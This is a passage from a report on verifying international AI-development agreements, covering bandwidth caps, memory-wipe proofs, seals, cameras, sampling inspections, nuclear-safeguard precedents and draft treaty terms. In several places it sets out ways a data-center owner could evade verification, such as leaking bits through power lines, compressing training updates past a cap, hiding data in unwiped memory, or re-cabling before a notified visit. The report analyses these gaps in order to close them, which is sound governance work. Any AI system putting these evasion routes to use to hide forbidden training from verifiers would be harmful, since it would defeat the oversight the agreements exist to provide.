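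| The cables of the taps and sensors | Whether each tap and computer comes from the party that is supposed to have made it | |
| The area around the building | Any tamper-evident seals | |

Continuous monitoring is a heavy burden in a large data center because every repair brings people and parts across the boundary. At the repair rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 14 repairs a day.

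The owner might also send data out through the power lines or as radio waves. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

Small secrets are much harder to contain. An owner could secretly test two training methods on the monitored GPUs and send out a single bit showing which worked better. Instructions can also get in easily, because Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages in customers' prompts. They say that detecting such secret work would require additional checks on how busy the GPUs are. The counters discussed earlier could provide these checks, but using them would again require trusting the host and the GPU.

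### Bandwidth limits and the backend network

If an agreement allows only inference on a cluster, the verifier can make training there much slower by limiting how fast the pods exchange data. A language model can usually run within a single pod, so inference rarely requires the backend links between pods. If those links are removed, the verifier can easily confirm it by checking that the cables are gone.

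The owner could still send training data over the frontend network, where a 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry one terabyte in 20 seconds, so the verifier would also cap the frontend's speed. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would leave enough bandwidth for the answers from Cankaya's unit of 256 GPUs. Sending one update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would then take about 2.2 hours, which would make ordinary training as impractical as it is over the slow links out of a fixed set.

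The decentralized training methods mentioned earlier might get around the cap. If the owner compressed each update a hundredfold and exchanged updates every five minutes, sending one would take only 80 seconds. Researchers have trained some models roughly this way, but it is unclear how well it would work for the largest models across hundreds of pods. The taps provide a second defense, since a compressed update would not match any answer that the declared model could have produced.

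A cap also restricts some permitted work. A pod that generates video needs to send far more data than one that generates text, and a cap high enough for video would leave more room for training.

### Memory wipes

Even with slow links, a pod could train its own copy of a model for days and share the result later. Regularly erasing the pod's memory would destroy this progress, as long as the pod could then reload only approved models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wipes every few minutes, so that a new version of a model is erased before the owner can finish copying it to other servers. It estimates that a set of strong measures, including these wipes, could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough.

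The verifier can't simply order the machine to delete its data, because the machine might falsely report that it had done so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an account by an engineering company of its own tests, uses a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine calculates enough data from it to fill its memory. The value at each location n is

L(n) = H(n || L(p1) || … || L(pk)),

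where H is a hash function and p1 to pk are other locations whose values the machine has to calculate first. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and sets a strict time limit. A machine that had kept old data in some locations would have to recalculate the missing values, which takes too long.

In the tests, a server's CPU could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheating machine would have time for about 40,900 within a 1-millisecond limit. Amodo Design therefore arranged the calculation so that recovering any value the verifier might request takes at least 65,536 hashes.

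| System | Time or result |
|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | Wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, and all of an attached drive |
| One tray of a GB200 rack, without disks | About 43 minutes, estimated from tests on H200 hardware |
| One GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks | More than 24 hours, estimated from a test on a one-terabyte drive |

These figures correct Amodo Design's first version, which left out part of the security requirement. The disks take so long because they do not sustain their advertised speed. The test drive started at about 4,000 megabytes per second but slowed to between 70 and 180 after about 12 gigabytes. Keeping disks outside the pod would avoid most of this delay.

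Even at 43 minutes, a wipe takes too long to repeat every few minutes. Wiping once a day would use about 3% of the pod's working time, and wiping every two hours would use more than a third. The pod would also have to reload its model after each wipe, which would take another 2.2 hours for a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second. It would therefore need a separate, fast, one-way link from a store of approved models.

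Some memory always goes unwiped because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to reduce this to less than 1 gigabyte. If every four-GPU tray in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs kept 1 gigabyte, the total would be about 25 terabytes, enough to hide a large model in pieces. Flash drives also contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach, and Cankaya lists the possible misuse of such leftovers as an open question.

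The owner could also move data to another machine during the wipe and bring it back afterward. The time limit doesn't prevent this, since a machine can fetch data from a neighbor in one or two microseconds, far less than a millisecond. The verifier would have to disconnect each pod or wipe all the connected machines at once, including the network switches, which have their own memory and which Amodo Design does not yet know how to wipe.

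## Site inspections: what must be checked at each distance

Trusted devices reduce inspectors' on-site work, but none of the designs described so far eliminates it. Inspectors still have to confirm that an enclosure is intact, that a declared server still contains the declared GPUs, or that no cable leaves the building without a tap. How much they have to check depends on where the trusted host is.

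### One hall, five positions

The table places the trusted host at five distances from the GPUs in a hypothetical hall of 1,024 GPUs, with eight in each of 128 servers. The comparison is an original analysis that applies the designs above, and nobody has tested it in a real hall. It assumes that the devices' signing keys are safe.

| Trusted host | Remote checks that still hold | Connections left unproven | What the inspector checks |
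|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in with each GPU | Signed record of what enters and leaves the GPU, even if the owner moves it | Links between enclosures, unless the sealed device encrypts them | 1,024 enclosures |
| In the same server | Identity and firmware of each GPU, and its current session with the host | Any other host or GPU connected between checks, and cables that leave the server | 128 chassis |
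| In another server in the hall | Identity and firmware of each GPU, and long delays in timed challenges | Which host controls each GPU, and every cable between servers | 128 chassis and about 2,200 cables |
| At the cluster's edge | Whether traffic through the taps matches the declared work | All wiring inside the hall, and any way out that has no tap | The whole boundary |
| Off site | Identity and firmware of each GPU, and its rough location | All of the above, including whether the GPUs are in the hall at all | The GPUs, chassis, cables and boundary |

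The count of 2,176 cables assumes one backend cable for each GPU, another 1,024 between two layers of 64-port switches, and one frontend cable for each server. The inspector would also have to check the 48 switches.

Placing the trusted host in the server gives the inspector the fewest items to check. Sealing a device in with each GPU means eight times as many, but lets the owner rearrange the hall freely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) still lists designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an open challenge in its summary of research needs, but ordinary seals for 128 chassis are available now.

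Moving the trusted host outside the server changes what an inspection can prove. A broken seal stays broken until the inspector arrives, but an owner can move an unsealed cable after one visit and put it back before the next. Checking 2,176 cables therefore proves only how the hall was wired that day, so encrypted links or cameras have to cover the time between visits.

A boundary can't be reduced to a list of items. An inspector who checks 90% of the walls, ducts and doors has not ruled out a cable through the other 10%, and one cable is enough to carry a model out of the site. If the trusted host is off site, timing can at best place the GPUs within tens of kilometers, so the inspector has to check nearly everything in person.

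An intermediate choice is to draw the boundary around a pod. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything else. Inspectors and cameras could confirm that the outside links are slow without seeing any of the owner's code. The hall would have eight such pods of 16 servers each, and the inspector could concentrate on the few cables that leave them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware. The empty space would also make an extra cable easier to see.

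### What inspectors do in the hall

An inspection starts from a register of what should be at the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would require a register for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 GPUs. Each country would record the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the AI chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

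The inspector compares the serial numbers of the GPUs in the hall with the register. A printed number is easy to copy, so the inspector should also have each GPU attest with its registered key. A missing GPU matters as much as an extra one, since it may be working somewhere else. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

**Seals.** The inspector compares each seal with the record from the last visit.

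**Cables.** The inspector follows each cable from port to port and compares the route with the declared layout. Undeclared cables are harder to check for, so the inspector also has to look at ports that the owner says are empty.

**Power.** At the B200's maximum of 1,200 watts each, 1,024 GPUs draw about 1.23 megawatts. An undeclared eight-GPU server would add 9.6 kilowatts, or 0.8%. If the verifier can predict the hall's power use only to within 5%, about six extra servers could go unnoticed. A power meter can therefore reveal a second hall on the same supply, but probably not one extra server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate for this method.

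**Camera records.** Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. The recordings could show whether anyone had swapped or tampered with a chip, or changed the links that limit a pod's bandwidth. Harack and colleagues add infrared cameras, sound detectors, radar and motion sensors. These could show that someone had opened a server, but not what the server was computing.

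**Parts for examination.** Inspectors can take a few GPUs or network cards to a laboratory to check for sabotage at the factory, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. If a whole production run has the same back door, every sample contains it, although the laboratory may not find it.

The owner may suspect inspectors of altering parts that go back into service, so Harack and colleagues propose a jointly run facility where both sides watch the tests. The draft treaty forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility. The two sides would have to agree whether this ban covers network cards, which store their firmware in flash memory.

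### How many servers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to open every server in a large cluster. If D of its N servers are altered and the inspector checks n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n).

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n servers from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered server. Suppose two of ten servers are altered and the inspector checks three. Of the 120 possible samples, 56 contain neither altered server, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

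| Servers in the cluster | Altered | Inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 125 (1%) | 300 | 95% |
| 12,500 | 990 (8%) | 37 | 95% |
| 128 | 1 | 10 | 8% |
| 128 | 1 | 64 | 50% |
| 128 | 1 | 122 | 95% |

In a large cluster, the sample size depends mainly on the share of altered servers. If the cluster had 125,000 servers and 1% were altered, about 300 inspections would still give a 95% chance of including at least one altered server. The second row uses 990 servers, the number an owner would need to perform 10^26 operations within a year. A violation that large is easy to detect by sampling, provided inspectors can recognize an altered server.

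The formula assumes that inspectors always notice when a server they examine has been altered, but they may not. If they notice only half of the altered servers they examine, 300 inspections in the first example give a 78% chance of detection, and they need about 600 to get back to 95%. A skilled owner could hide the alterations much better. If each of the 990 altered servers had only a 0.5% chance of showing a sign of tampering, as assumed earlier, checking 300 servers would expose the owner about 11% of the time, compared with more than 99% for checking all 12,500. Better seals would then help more than a slightly larger sample.

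Sampling is a poor way to find a single altered server in the 128-server hall. An inspector who opens n servers has an n/128 chance of finding it, and so has to open nearly all of them to be confident.

Whether one altered server matters depends on the rule being verified. Its eight GPUs could not reach 10^26 operations in any realistic time, but they would need only 36 days to perform 10^22, the level above which the draft treaty requires approval for a training run. The alteration could also be a hidden link connecting the whole hall to undeclared GPUs elsewhere. In a hall this small, a verifier worried about such a link should check every server.

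The owner must not learn the sample in advance. Inspectors can draw it after they arrive, and the two sides can generate the random numbers together if the owner fears that inspectors will pick particular machines for other reasons. Inspectors should also return to some servers already checked. If they visited 13 new servers a month, they would cover the hall in ten months, but the owner could safely open any server they had just inspected.

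### What nuclear safeguards show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used a combination of seals, cameras and visits to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors. They say it monitors over 700 declared facilities, which gives an average of roughly 33 seals and two cameras per facility.

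These figures show that an international body can maintain seals and cameras in many countries at once. But a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs could need more seals than the IAEA has installed worldwide, since putting two on each of its 12,500 servers would take 25,000. Sealing whole racks or pods would reduce the number, but every repair would then break a seal that covers more GPUs.

Short-notice visits have precedents too. Under an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, inspectors can ask for access to look for undeclared material and may interview operators. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states had accepted such terms by June 2025. The agency also called for a special inspection in North Korea after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in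 another member's territory.

The closest precedent for monitoring a site's boundary is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors stationed at the gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it, but they could not enter the vehicle or the factory. Guards at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks, because a drive that holds a large AI model fits in a pocket.

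Nuclear material is also easier to detect because it is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that AI chips give off no such signal. Inspectors can also swab surfaces in a nuclear plant and find traces of past work, but a GPU that has wiped its memory contains no comparable trace of a forbidden training run. Inspectors of AI clusters therefore depend much more on evidence that seals and cameras collected at the time.

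The IAEA also works only with the consent of its member states, and its system took decades to build. Its record is better evidence that the methods work than that they could be introduced quickly.

### Three sets of inspection terms

Three policy documents propose inspections of AI data centers, and they differ most on how often inspectors need to be there.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
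|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Count the chips and confirm that they stay in place | Confirm that chips are not doing prohibited work | Confirm that hardware and wiring match the declared design |
| Presence on site | Visits to check a random sample of chips, with cameras and monitored exits if visits are too infrequent | Continuous verification, which may include resident inspectors | Intensive at first, then after hardware changes, on request and at random |
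| What could reduce the visits | Chips that can securely report their own location | Secure monitoring features on the chips | A complete first check, followed by monitoring with sensors |

Scher and Thiergart treat physical access as a substitute for technology that isn't ready. They estimated in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips within a year, while chips secure enough to report their own location were at least two years away. The same institute's draft treaty, from a year later, requires verification on site at all times because it assumes that owners could bypass current remote monitoring. Inspectors from both the United States and China would also have to give written approval, at the facility, for each training run above 10^22 operations.

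Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to leave after the first full check, with tamper-evident hardware and sensors preserving its result. This plan suits a hall with sealed servers. The draft treaty would keep inspectors on site continuously, which suits a hall where the verifier trusts only the boundary. Until someone shows that the seals work against a state, continuous inspection is the safer starting point, and the parties could relax it as the hardware passes tests.

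The draft treaty gives the most detail on short-notice visits. The inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and the inspected and requesting countries would both have to approve the inspectors.

Two of these terms look weak. The treaty's Executive Council must agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The second weak term is the 24 hours, which is long enough to put unsealed cables back. If moving one cable takes five minutes, ten technicians could restore one backend cable for each of the 1,024 GPUs in under nine hours. Searching vehicles at the gate would stop them from taking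 equipment away but not from moving cables inside the site.

Inspectors also have to find the sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to find, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A second hall of 1,024 GPUs might therefore escape notice however carefully inspectors examined the first. To find such places, the draft relies on national intelligence, whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory.

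### The cost of inspectors

Harack and colleagues think the main remaining problem with human inspectors is the number of chips to check. They cite a count of 3.76 million data-center GPUs shipped by NVIDIA in 2023 alone, and conclude that checking every chip often would be infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today but labor-intensive.

The staff time needed for inspections depends heavily on the position of the trusted host. If an inspector needs half an hour to check a server, the 128-server hall would take 64 hours, or less than two working weeks for one person. A cluster of 12,500 servers would take 6,250 hours, about three years of one person's work, but a sample of 300 would take only 150 hours, or 600 hours a year if done four times. Guarding a single entrance around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or full-time work for about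 five people. Boundary checks can therefore take far more staff time than seals, even before anyone inspects the walls.

These costs are small compared with the price of the hardware in a large cluster. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,024 would cost about $32 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year, guarding one entrance costs $1 million a year, which is about 3% of the price of 1,024 GPUs but only 0.03% of the price of 100,000. The draft treaty would let the verifier require countries to move their chips into fewer facilities, which would spread the cost of each guard over more GPUs.

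Inspectors can save time by combining tasks. An inspector who came to watch the hall's weekly GPU repair and checked ten other servers each time would examine as many servers in 13 weeks as the hall contains.

### The operator's secrets

An inspector who enters a sensitive site may learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would expose the arrangements protecting his rule, according to a history that Harack and colleagues cite. A company may worry about revealing its network layout, and an army about revealing where its computers are.

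Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors learn little by looking around a data center. They can see the building, equipment and cables, which they need to check under the agreement, but can't read a model or its training data from them. The paper advises countries to keep AI hardware away from military equipment so that inspecting the hardware doesn't expose the equipment. Inspectors can also follow strict rules about what they carry and where they look. Arms control inspectors followed such rules, and sometimes measured an object from the outside while it stayed covered.

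Military computers are harder to accommodate. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That may be necessary to get a military to agree, but it makes inspections lightest where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may also see the different treatment as unfair.

Harack and colleagues suggest an alternative that they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a small data center built into a shipping container, seal it and let the owner take it to a secret location. The data center would keep sending signed evidence that nobody had opened it. If contact was lost for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for another inspection.

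The sensor readings could still reveal the container's location. A rival could cause an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, see exactly when the sensors reacted, and calculate the container's position from several such events. Harack and colleagues propose shielding the container, using less precise sensors, and analyzing the readings only in a system that hides their timing. Each of these measures would also give the verifier less information about tampering.

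### Changes between visits

A visit shows the state of the hall on one day, and the owner can change it between visits. Using all 1,024 GPUs, the hall could perform 10^24 operations, the most that the draft treaty allows for a training run, in about 28 days, which would fit between two quarterly updates of the register.

If inspectors visit at random, every 90 days on average, and leave no seals or cameras behind, the owner has about a 73% chance of finishing a 28-day run before anyone arrives. Monthly visits would lower that to about 39%. Both figures assume the inspectors come without warning. With a day's notice, an owner who had only moved cables could restore them before each visit.

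Seals, cameras and guarded exits solve most of this problem because they collect evidence while the inspector is away. More frequent visits then mainly shorten the delay before the verifier finds out about a violation. That delay matters if the other side has to respond before the owner can use the new model.

An agreement also needs a rule for periods when the evidence fails, such as when a camera breaks or too many seals are damaged at once. The draft treaty requires the owner to switch off chips whose use the verifier cannot check well enough, and inspectors or approved devices must then confirm that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running GPU is doing, since anyone in the room can see a disconnected power cable.
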